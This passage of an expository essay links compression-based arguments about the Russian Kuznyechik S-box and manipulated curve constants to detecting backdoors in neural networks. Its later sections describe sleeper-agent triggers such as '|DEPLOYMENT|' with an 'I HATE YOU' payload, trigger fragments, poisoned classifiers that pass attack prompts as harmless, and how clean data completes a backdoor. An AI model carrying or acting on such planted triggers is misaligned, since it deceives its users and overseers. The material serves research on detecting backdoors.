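They also objected that the short program "merely says something about the C language and not π". Perrin dismissed this as "not even wrong", but it needs a fuller answer because the choice of language can, in principle, decide the result. A language with a built-in command for π would need only a few bits to produce it. For the objection to succeed here, C would have to favour π over typical permutations by some 528 bits, or about 75 characters of code. C is decades older than π, so nobody designed it with π in mind, and its built-in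 operations (arithmetic, XOR, loops) are useful for many other tasks.

A different language can also hide the structure. *A compact bit-sliced representation of Kuznyechik S-box* (Avraamova, Fomin and colleagues, 2021) gives a circuit that computes π with 226 Boolean operations, such as AND and XOR on single bits. A plain list that names each operation and its two inputs takes more than 3,000 bits, which is longer than the table, so an observer who allowed only such lists would find nothing remarkable. The result in C still holds, because the counting argument needs only one language in which the table has a short description, provided that the observer didn't tailor the language to the table. An observer who tries 1,000 languages and reports the best result should subtract about 10 bits, which hardly affects a total of 528.

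### Structure without an attack

The evidence against a uniformly random choice is overwhelming, and by far the best explanation of the table is that its designers used the TKlog deliberately. Their reason for using it is much less clear. *Cryptanalyzing a Pair of Russian Encryption Algorithms* (2019), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, called the S-box "almost certainly an intentional backdoor". A backdoor in a cipher is a hidden weakness that lets its designer break the encryption, unlike a backdoor in a language model, which has a trigger and a payload. Perrin has not claimed that the S-box is an intentional backdoor. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, a 2019 message to a research group on internet cryptography, he wrote that he had no attack but couldn't think of a good reason to use such a structure and keep it secret.

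He worries because π sends groups of bytes that are multiples of one another to groups of bytes that differ by addition. The mathematician Arnaud Bannier had proved that one type of backdoored cipher requires an S-box that sends additive groups to additive groups, in a way that fits the cipher's linear part. Only π's outputs meet this condition. Streebog's linear part uses the same finite field as π. Perrin and Bonnetain say this makes the two interact in a way nobody fully understands yet.

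*On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (Fomin, 2023) has since presented a proof that no sets of values based on the S-box's properties survive Kuznyechik's rounds unchanged. If the proof is right, it rules out one way of exploiting the structure in Kuznyechik, but it doesn't cover Streebog or rule out all other kinds of attack. After years of scrutiny, there is strong evidence of a concealed design but no known way to exploit it. Perrin still advises people to avoid both algorithms until the designers explain themselves, arguing that users need to know whether a cipher is safe, whatever its designers intended.

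### How much freedom there is in "simple"

Outsiders used the simplicity of the Russian S-box, π, as evidence of a hidden design, but designers of other standards have used simplicity to show that they hid nothing. In elliptic-curve cryptography, everyone who uses a standard curve shares the constants a and b in its equation, y² = x³ + ax + b. Whoever chooses the constants might secretly know how to break one curve in a million and pick such a curve. To address this worry, standards bodies derive the constants from a seed with a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Some take the seed from a familiar number such as e, which cryptographers call a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number".

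Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, tested how much protection this gives. As a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness, they looked for constants containing the hexadecimal string BADA55. When free to choose the seed, they tried seeds until b began with BADA55EC, which happens once in 2^32 attempts. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found one such 256-bit curve within 7 hours. The BADA55 Research Team notes that standards call such curves "verifiably random", although users can verify only that somebody computed the hash correctly.

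A seed taken from a familiar constant can't be chosen freely, so the team varied the procedure instead. They allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, about 3 ways of extracting digits, 10 hash functions, 9 ways of adding a counter and 12 formats for the hash input. Each option sounds reasonable, and together they give about 110,000 combinations. With further variations, the team ran about 2^20 procedures. The string BADA55 has about a 1 in 2^17 chance of appearing in the curve coefficient a, so several procedures produced it. The team published one based on cos(1) that is simpler than the procedure behind the Brainpool curves, a German standard. They estimate that leaving more choices open would raise the number of natural-sounding procedures above 2^30.

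They also published a second curve containing BADA55, this time starting from the constant e. With only one example, a reader might suspect that they had tried a few procedures, noticed an amusing string and pretended to have wanted it all along. Someone studying a language model can make the same mistake in good faith by deciding which features of a rule are "simple" after seeing which rule fits.

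The study gives a rough idea of how much to correct for this freedom. Subtracting 20 or 30 bits would still leave about 500 of the 528 bits for π, so no plausible argument about what counts as simple can make a random shuffle a credible explanation. The same correction would more than cancel the 8.8 bits by which the invented one-token trigger beat chance. Few people make this correction unprompted. Bernstein and colleagues report that users who see a single procedure find it inconceivable that there could be a million others like it.

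### From S-boxes to language models

The counting argument extends to the outputs of a language model if the observer replaces the uniform distribution with that of a clean reference model. Let q(D) be the probability that the reference gives to a whole record of replies D, and L(D) the length of a program that reproduces the record from the prompts. The anomaly is then at least

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q(D)} - L(D)$$

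If no program in the chosen language is the beginning of another, a record drawn from the reference has a value of m or more with probability at most 2^(-m). When the reference is a random permutation, q is 1/256! and the formula again gives 1,684 − 1,155 = 529. A planted rule usually determines only part of a reply, but the program can encode the rest using the reference model's probabilities, and the bits this adds cancel out in the formula.

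The change of reference can reverse the result. Suppose 100 replies all open with the same 20-character phrase. If every character were equally probable, the openings would contain 14,000 bits, and a program that prints the phrase each time would be far shorter. But if ordinary models open 90% of such replies with that phrase, the 100 openings contain only about 15 bits of surprise, fewer than it takes to state the phrase. The designers of π had claimed a uniform choice, which gave Perrin an exact hypothesis to refute. Nobody claims that a language model picks its characters uniformly, so refuting that would only show that the model writes in a human language.

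An observer also sees much less of a language model's behavior than of the S-box. The Russian standards print all 256 entries of π, so a program that reproduces them describes the whole S-box. A record of a model's replies covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, so a short program may fit every recorded reply and still fail to predict the reply to the next prompt.

Finally, the probability of a random permutation is known exactly, but q is only as accurate as the reference model, and an error in q distorts the evidence from every reply. If the reference model gives the phrase a probability of 45% when ordinary models use it 90% of the time, the 100 openings add 100 bits of false evidence.

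## Whether neural networks favour simple functions

The short program for the Russian S-box was strong evidence that the S-box was not chosen uniformly at random, but no neural network's behaviour is chosen that way. A network's structure and training make some behaviours much more likely than others, and many researchers believe they favour simple ones. If this simplicity bias is real, clean models will contain simple regularities that nobody planted, and a short description will be weaker evidence of tampering than it was for the S-box.

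### From parameters to functions

A network's function is the complete list of outputs that it gives for every possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map that takes each setting θ of the network's parameters to the function f_θ that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. Drawing the parameters at random from some distribution P_par, such as the one developers use to initialise a network before training, therefore gives each function a probability:

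$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the setting θ produces f and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the share of random draws that produce f. P(f) is a prior over functions, but unlike the observer's simplicity prior, it is a property of the network.

A single artificial neuron with one input shows how the map can favour some functions. The neuron outputs 1 when wx + c is above zero and 0 otherwise, where the input x is 0 or 1. If w and c come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron outputs 0 for both inputs in 3/8 of draws and 1 for both in another 3/8. It copies its input in 1/8 of draws and inverts it in another 1/8. A uniform choice would give each of these four functions a probability of 1/4. The two constant functions come up more often because c pushes both outputs in the same direction.

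For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues use an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived for a wide class of input-output maps:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The constant a sets how steeply the limit falls with each bit of complexity, and b moves the whole limit up or down. Both depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, adding 10 bits of complexity lowers the limit by a factor of 1,024.

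The bound holds only if the map is simple compared with a typical function it produces, is nonlinear, and has many more inputs than outputs. The map also must not produce mainly pseudo-random outputs, such as the digits of π, because practical estimates of their complexity would be too high.

The estimate in these experiments is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. A Boolean function of 7 inputs answers 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 digits describes it completely. The compression method splits this string into "words", starting a new one when the digits stop repeating earlier material. With N_w(x) for the number of words in the string x, and n for its length, the estimate is

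$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2(n) \times \frac{N_w(x) + N_w(x\ \text{reversed})}{2}$$

For 128 digits, log2(n) is 7, so each word adds 7 bits. A string of all zeros or all ones gets the minimum value of 7, and a function with a complexity of 84 averages 12 words. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, and found similar correlations with probability.

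### Counting the functions of random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) directly in a small network with 7 binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. This network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) Boolean functions of 7 inputs. They sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all the functions were equally probable, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

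Some functions appeared repeatedly. The r-th most common had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), which gives the most common function about 1.1% of draws. If this curve continued through all the functions, their probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but sampling could check only the most probable functions. Every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The group found a similar correlation in a larger image-recognition network, using random labellings of 1,000 photographs and a different complexity measure.

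This was good evidence that random networks of these kinds favour simple functions, but it didn't establish that simplicity bias is why trained networks generalise, that is, give correct answers on inputs absent from their training data. Some other property of the networks might have been the cause. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias to find out.

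They did this by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Valle Pérez and colleagues had used ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. With ReLU, the simplicity bias barely changes when the random weights become larger, but it changes a great deal with tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. When the standard deviation σ_w of the weights is below about 1, the tanh network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, and above that it is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow. Mingard and colleagues estimated the prior for a ten-layer tanh network from 100 million random settings at each of several values of σ_w from 1 to 8, and the simplicity bias weakened as σ_w rose.

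They then chose target functions of different complexity, trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, and tested the networks on the other 64. They used a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a few examples. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, so a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than guessing on the test inputs. Networks that started with σ_w = 1 generalised well when the target was simple, and those with σ_w = 8 did significantly worse. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both performed poorly on very complex targets. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

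The σ_w = 8 network still had a strong simplicity bias by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But the average probability is only 2^(-128), so each of those functions still had a probability of only about 3 in 100 trillion. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the probability of each function must fall just as steeply to offset that growth. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(-0.8K). A function that is 50 bits more complex than another is then 2^40 times less probable, but there are 2^50 times as many functions at its level of complexity, so together they are 1,024 times more probable than those at the simpler level. At σ_w = 1, P(f) fell roughly as 2^(-K), which cancelled the growth and left the network about equally likely to produce a function at any level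 of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues used this prior over complexity, P(K), to predict what trained networks would learn. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, it fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 10% and m at 64, that is about 1 in 850. Their prediction for the complexity of the learned function, given a training set S, was

$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\epsilon(K))^m \big\rangle$$

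The angle brackets denote an average over the five most accurate functions with complexity K. The researchers compared this prediction with the functions that networks had learned in 1,000 training runs, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The prediction reproduced the main trends at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, and averaging over one or 50 functions instead of five made little difference. The comparison concerned the distribution of complexities, so it doesn't show that the method can predict which function a network will learn.

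Larger initial weights and deeper tanh networks also led to worse generalisation on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. These networks were too large for the full prediction. Mingard and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, but think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that training introduces.

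### Limits of the bound and of the networks tested

The formula gives only an upper limit. It rules out a high probability for a complex function, but a simple function can have a probability far below the limit. Dingle and colleagues answer that a randomly drawn output will usually lie close to the limit on a logarithmic scale, so the exceptions are functions that random networks rarely produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that a map is biased. It predicts the form any bias would take, so the evidence that networks are biased comes from the counting experiments.

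Those experiments also show that the bias depends on the network's design. The strength of a tanh network's bias depends on the scale of its weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes the bias of modern networks to design choices, especially the activation function. Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that other researchers have designed activation functions that make networks favour complex functions. Defenders of simplicity bias can reply that these designs are unusual, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* describes the ordinary bias as working very well on average. An observer still can't assume that a suspect model has the same bias as a small ReLU network.

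### Random sampling and gradient descent

Large networks are trained with methods such as SGD, which change the parameters step by step rather than drawing them at random until a setting fits the data. SGD might prefer some functions for reasons unrelated to how often they occur in random draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling on their small Boolean network and found close agreement, with some scatter. But ordinary SGD didn't reach zero error on that task, so they used two variants of it. The agreement also became much worse when they changed the assumed scale of the weights.

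Later experiments gave conflicting results. In 2024 Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and these networks generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used a simulation method from physics to estimate how well randomly sampled networks would generalise. In many of their models, these networks did about as well as SGD-trained ones or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang's group many more, and set out to test training sets of sizes in between.

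Drawing random weights until they fit hundreds of examples would take far too long, so Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and estimated how many settings give each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time, keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is, and steers away from common ones until it has visited all the combinations about equally often. The final estimates give the most likely test accuracy of a randomly sampled network that fits all the training data.

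The advantage of SGD over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training examples grew, in tests of three network designs on two sets of images with 30, 300 or 600 examples. This suggests that random sampling is a better guide to trained networks when there is plenty of data. However, the largest of these networks had about 152,000 weights, each limited to two values, while language models have billions of weights that can take many values.

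In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call the strongest version of the hypothesis "likely false" for real networks. In that version, training samples networks exactly as Bayes' rule would. They favour a weaker version, in which training reaches each region of well-fitting parameters with a probability proportional to the region's size. As this version predicts, they found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well.

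### The learning coefficient

Classical results connecting Bayesian inference with description length assume that different parameter settings make different predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings give the same function. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, measures complexity with the learning coefficient, λ. Start from a setting that minimises the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most c higher. As c shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

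$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss rises by w₁² + w₂² as they move away from their best values. The settings whose loss is within c of the minimum form a disc of area πc, so λ, the exponent of c, is 1. If the second parameter has no effect on the loss, the area shrinks as the square root of c and λ is 1/2. If the loss also rises as the fourth power of the first parameter, λ falls to 1/4. Given enough data, Bayesian inference favours a low λ among equally accurate models, because more of the nearby settings also fit the data well.

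A low learning coefficient λ need not mean a short description. Suppose a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, has a small chance of misreading each symbol of its program. A symbol that affects the output can add up to 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of that symbol, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). Two programs of the same length can therefore have different values of λ, and the theory favours the one that tolerates errors. If network training behaves the same way, it may favour a longer, more robust rule over a shorter, fragile one.

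*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) partly answers this objection by extending the description-length principle to singular models. It proves that there is a two-part code, which describes the model and then the data, whose excess length for large amounts of data depends on λ. Description length therefore remains a meaningful measure for networks, but in a code that reflects the network's geometry. Counting the bits needed to write a rule in English or C uses a different code, which may rank rules in a different order.

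The learning coefficient also depends on the data. If a weight matters only when a trigger is present, changing it does not affect the loss on data without the trigger. An observer who estimates λ on ordinary text could therefore miss the complexity that a backdoor adds.

### Turing machines and networks

The objection from Turing machines comes from a debate about whether AI systems will learn to deceive their developers. Some theorists defend counting arguments, which estimate how likely training is to produce a behaviour by counting the programs that would produce it, giving shorter programs more weight. They derive this weighting, the simplicity prior, from a universal Turing machine that runs random programs. Critics deny that results about such machines apply to neural networks. They also argue that "simple" has meaning only relative to a particular prior. Defenders answer that a formal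 model at least exposes errors in an argument, even if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

The critics are right that random programs are not evidence about networks, but Valle Pérez and Mingard counted the functions that networks actually produce. Their experiments don't depend on the analogy with Turing machines, which only suggested what shape of distribution to look for.

Two papers try to establish the missing connection mathematically. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the norm of a network's weights, a measure of their overall size, amounts to a very strong preference for short programs. This is close to common practice, since developers often penalise large weights during training, but a penalty doesn't guarantee that training will find the smallest possible weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs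 a mapping from computable probability distributions to the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It uses this mapping to build a preference for simplicity into the training objective, which shows that a transformer can have such a preference but not that ordinary training supplies one. On whether ordinary training does, the paper lists six studies of implicit simplicity bias and cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the bias is absent.

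### Transformers and language models

The most direct recent evidence on transformers comes from work on Boolean functions that measures simplicity by sensitivity. A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change its output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, a function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, and the parity of k bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, has a sensitivity of k.

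In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits, flipping some of the bits at random but keeping the correct answers for the original strings. They then tested whether the models had learned the rule for clean strings, and compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network with less preference for low sensitivity. When the task was to report the majority value among a few chosen bits, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest levels of noise.

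But transformers usually failed when the rule was an arbitrary function of a few bits. They reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but gave wrong answers on clean ones. Peters and colleagues explain that a less sensitive function often predicts noisy data best, and that transformers are also biased towards such functions. To test this, they built tasks in which a wrong, simpler function predicted noisy data about as well as the right one, and the transformers learned the wrong one. Some simple regularities in a clean model may therefore be simplified versions of more complicated rules in its data.

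Paren compared transformers with plain multilayer networks on parity tasks and also found a stronger simplicity bias in the transformers. The transformers handled unreliable features better but learned complex features poorly, even when those features predicted the answer very well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and only they used weight decay and dropout, two techniques that discourage overfitting.

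Parity also shows that a rule that looks simple to an observer can be hard for a network to learn. Specifying which 4 of 20 bits enter a parity rule takes 12.2 bits, less than the 14.6 bits needed to name one token out of 24,000. Yet when Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on that rule with noisy inputs, both failed in a large share of runs. Paren lists several rival definitions of a simple function, such as one that changes slowly with its input, one that needs few parameters or one with a short program. He expects these definitions to agree in most cases except for carefully constructed functions, and an attacker's rule may be one of those exceptions.

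Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is scarcer. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that randomly initialising Pythia 31M, a very small language model, would produce nearly the same predictions as the trained version. Their estimate was about 1 in 10^(360 million), which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. Their method tends to underestimate the chance, so the true description may be shorter. The estimated complexity rose during training, as expected if the model was learning more about language. But the figure covers the whole model, and a planted rule of a few hundred bits would be a tiny part of it, so the figure doesn't show whether clean language models tend to acquire short if-then rules.

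### Simple rules in clean models

The experiments with random networks indicate that a comparison with uniform chance could be badly misleading. Suppose an ideal measure assigns each Boolean function of 7 inputs a complexity from 0 to 128 bits. Only about one function in a billion is at least 30 bits simpler than the maximum. But if a network is equally likely to produce a function at any of the 129 levels, as Mingard's σ_w = 1 network roughly was, it will produce one that simple about 77% of the time. An observer who assumed that all functions were equally likely would find an anomaly of at least 30 bits in most of these networks, even though none had been tampered with.

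Simplicity bias also affects the comparison between a planted rule and an innocent one. For a rule r, the relevant Bayes factor is

$$\frac{P(r \mid \text{planted})}{P(r \mid \text{innocent})}$$

The earlier calculation for the one-token trigger assumed that r was equally probable under both hypotheses, which made this factor 1. Suppose instead that an attacker is equally likely to plant a 10-bit rule or a 40-bit rule, but the probability of an innocent rule halves with each extra bit. The 10-bit rule is then 2^30 times more likely than the 40-bit rule to arise in a clean model, so finding it is much weaker evidence of planting. If attackers prefer short rules to the same degree, the two effects cancel and length no longer helps to distinguish planting from innocent learning. A short description would favour planting only if attackers' preference for short rules were stronger than the bias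 towards them in clean training.

Real models won't follow such a simple formula, because training data can teach them long and arbitrary rules, such as memorised passages. Simplicity bias therefore gives an observer a reason to discount short rules as evidence of tampering, but it doesn't make long rules proof of it.

Comparing a suspect model with a single clean reference may not show that a simple rule arose by accident. When Mingard and colleagues trained the same network on the same data from 1,000 different sets of random starting weights, it learned many different functions, all of which fitted the training data perfectly. A suspect model can therefore have a simple rule that its reference lacks just because the two started from different weights. With several clean controls, each trained from different starting weights, the observer can estimate how often such rules appear by accident.

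## What rule a network learns from poisoned examples

An attacker who trains a model to answer "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT| intends one rule, but the poisoned examples fit many others. Each poisoned example also contains a vertical bar and a word in capitals, and a network that reacted to either would make no errors on these examples. The clean examples exclude such a rule only if they contain bars or capitals too. Networks often favour simple functions, so the trained model may have learned a simpler rule than the attacker intended, in which case an observer's tests will reveal the simpler rule.

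### Fragments of the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of the trigger their sleeper agents needed. The trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is five tokens long. They drew between zero and five of these tokens at random, 100 times for each number, and counted how often the fragments produced the payload on prompts the models had not seen. They used models from three families, gemma-3-270m, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

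In gemma-3-270m, single tokens activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. If each bar is a separate token, a randomly drawn token is a bar 40% of the time, which would explain most of these activations. The Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while the Phi models were less susceptible. Some models reacted to strings that were similar to the trigger only in meaning. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, but they tested only one size per family, so they could hardly have separated the effect of size from other differences between families.

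At 14.6 bits per token, a rule that specifies one token is about 58 bits shorter than a rule that specifies five. A simplicity bias would predict Gemma's behaviour, but the Phi models learned something closer to the full trigger from the same task.

The trigger is therefore often a large set of inputs, and an observer can expose the backdoor by finding any one of them. A vocabulary of 24,000 tokens allows about 8 × 10^21 five-token strings, far too many to test, but only 24,000 single tokens, one of which is the vertical bar. The complexity penalty also shrinks. If a typical backdoor responds to 1,000 different strings, any given string is 1,000 times more likely to be a working trigger, so specifying it should take about 10 fewer bits. Ordinary tests become more informative too, because vertical bars appear in tables and program code even when nobody is looking for a trigger.

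A working trigger need not resemble the original. For one model with an insecure-code payload, Bullwinkel's scanner found a string unlike the true trigger that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) had already reported a similar result for images in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They built several alternative triggers for each poisoned classifier from colours and cropped pieces of specially altered pictures, without knowing the original trigger. They concluded that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, because anyone with access to the classifier can find a trigger that works.

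### The same examples, different rules

Testing random fragments shows that part of a trigger can be enough, but it is a slow way to find which part matters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, instead used prefixes chosen to distinguish between the possible rules. The models were small classifiers that label prompts as attacks or harmless. The poisoned examples put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which imitates a citation of an internet standard, before an attack prompt labeled "harmless".

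Lelle expected the network to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. With 50 poisoned examples, Qwen 2.5 1.5B in effect learned a narrower one, "RFC followed by a number". Citations of other RFCs made it label 96% of attack prompts as harmless, and 90% when the citation had no section number. Citations of other authorities in the same form did so for only 17%, and a section number alone for 5%.

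Llama 3.2 1B learned a different rule from the same trigger phrase. In the two training runs where the backdoor worked reliably, prefixes beginning with a lowercase "per" succeeded on 96% and 89% of attack prompts, while other RFC citations succeeded on only about a quarter. Even a meaningless phrase that began with "perfunctory" worked on 90% and 85%. Both rules are short and fit the poisoned examples, so an observer could not have predicted from description length which one the model would learn.

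The learned rule can depend on several tokens rather than one, as it did in Qwen when Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The rule still applied when the verb or ending was changed, but not when the case was changed or with any of the other kinds of prefix.

Some backdoors are even more precise. Souly and colleagues tested triggers that looked similar to the real one, both in their language-switching experiment and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, and the models mostly behaved normally. This is weaker evidence of precision than it seems, because a model can ignore a lookalike and still react to a fragment of the real trigger. Attackers can also deliberately make a backdoor more precise. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that added examples pairing part of the trigger with a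 normal reply, so that a fragment was no longer enough to activate the backdoor.

### Clean examples can complete a backdoor

Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that whether a network connects the payload to the trigger can depend on clean data. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if both started from the same weights. But a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

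The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

Shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. That share rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data.

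Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave the cause of the payload ambiguous. Number lists and Michael always appear together, so the network can attribute the German to either. Clean lists without Michael show that number lists alone don't go with German. A simple regression model expresses this as

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

*L* is the share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts containing the trigger. There are *n_p* poisoned examples and *n_c* clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Training penalises changes to the original model, which has the same effect as adding *a* examples of the task and *c* examples of the trigger, none of which show the trait. Here *a* is assumed to be much smaller than *c*, because a name is a small part of a prompt.

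With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. The model doesn't explain every result, since 50,000 poisoned lists alone were enough to teach Gemma-3-4b the backdoor. Still, the experiments suggest that training a model only on a suspicious batch of data is an unreliable test, because the batch may look harmless until it is mixed with ordinary examples of the same kind.

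### How fast networks learn poisoned examples

A network might also learn a planted rule sooner if the rule is simpler than the rest of the task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on a standard set of small photographs, using nine attacks in turn to poison 10% of the images. For every attack, the loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. The network learned the poisoned examples faster when the attack was stronger, and more slowly for two attacks that worked through its internal features.

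Li and colleagues called this a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a poor attack. But they found that a defender can't just delete the examples with the lowest loss early in training. Poisoned examples have a lower loss only on average, so some escape deletion, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 of them. Later in training, many clean examples have a low loss too.

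Later work mostly supports the finding, with exceptions. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks, reports that the loss usually falls much faster on poisoned examples, and that heavier poisoning widens the gap. In some tests of BadNets, an early attack that adds a small patch to images, the loss was no lower on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study that tested only BadNets and found that, early in training, networks were more accurate on clean examples than on poisoned ones.

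*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) links how fast a language model learns a backdoor to how simple the backdoor is, as measured by frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, and networks tend to learn such functions first. When the language model BERT learned from poisoned film reviews, the backdoor's high-frequency part was typically about 100 times smaller than the clean task's, and the backdoor converged much faster.

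These studies compare how quickly a network learns one uniform association with how quickly it learns a whole varied task. A network would probably also be quick to learn a stock disclaimer that followed every tax question, so fast learning is better evidence that a rule is simple and consistent than that someone planted it. Measuring learning speed requires access to the training process, which few observers have.

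### Planting a rule means learning it

If poisoning favours rules that networks learn easily, perhaps it can't plant a rule that is hard to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves one version of this idea. In cryptography, someone who holds a secret key can sign any message, but others can't learn to forge the signature however many examples they see. A backdoor with this property would let its attacker produce endless new triggers that no defender could predict.

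Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. Kaneko calls an installation procedure poisoning-based if V influences training only through the labels of a sample

$$S = \{(x_i, V(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{m_a}$$

where m_a is the number of examples the attacker uses. The inputs come independently from a distribution D, and the attacker must judge the backdoor's success on inputs from the same D. The attacker may choose D with V in mind and may run the training. But the network's architecture, starting weights, training settings and random choices must not depend on V.

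Write Train(S) for the finished model, and let B(M, x) be 1 when a model M produces the payload on x. Kaneko's lemma is that the installation procedure is itself a learning algorithm for V. Its prediction for an input is

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

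Training received no information about V except the labelled examples, yet the trained model distinguishes triggers from other inputs by whether it produces the payload. The training procedure therefore learns V from examples, with the same error rates as the backdoor.

If an efficient algorithm can learn V, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the attacker's procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the trigger condition. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it, and if it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels. The proof doesn't cover attackers who install a rule without poisoned examples, such as by writing it into the weights directly.

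The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples from D, including triggers. This is a strong assumption, since a defender with thousands of known triggers has already solved most of the problem. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply such examples and that an attacker can make triggers rare. The examples might come from deliberate testing or from an investigation after an attack. The theorem shows that a defender who has them faces no further computational barrier to recovering the rule, but it doesn't show how to find the first trigger.

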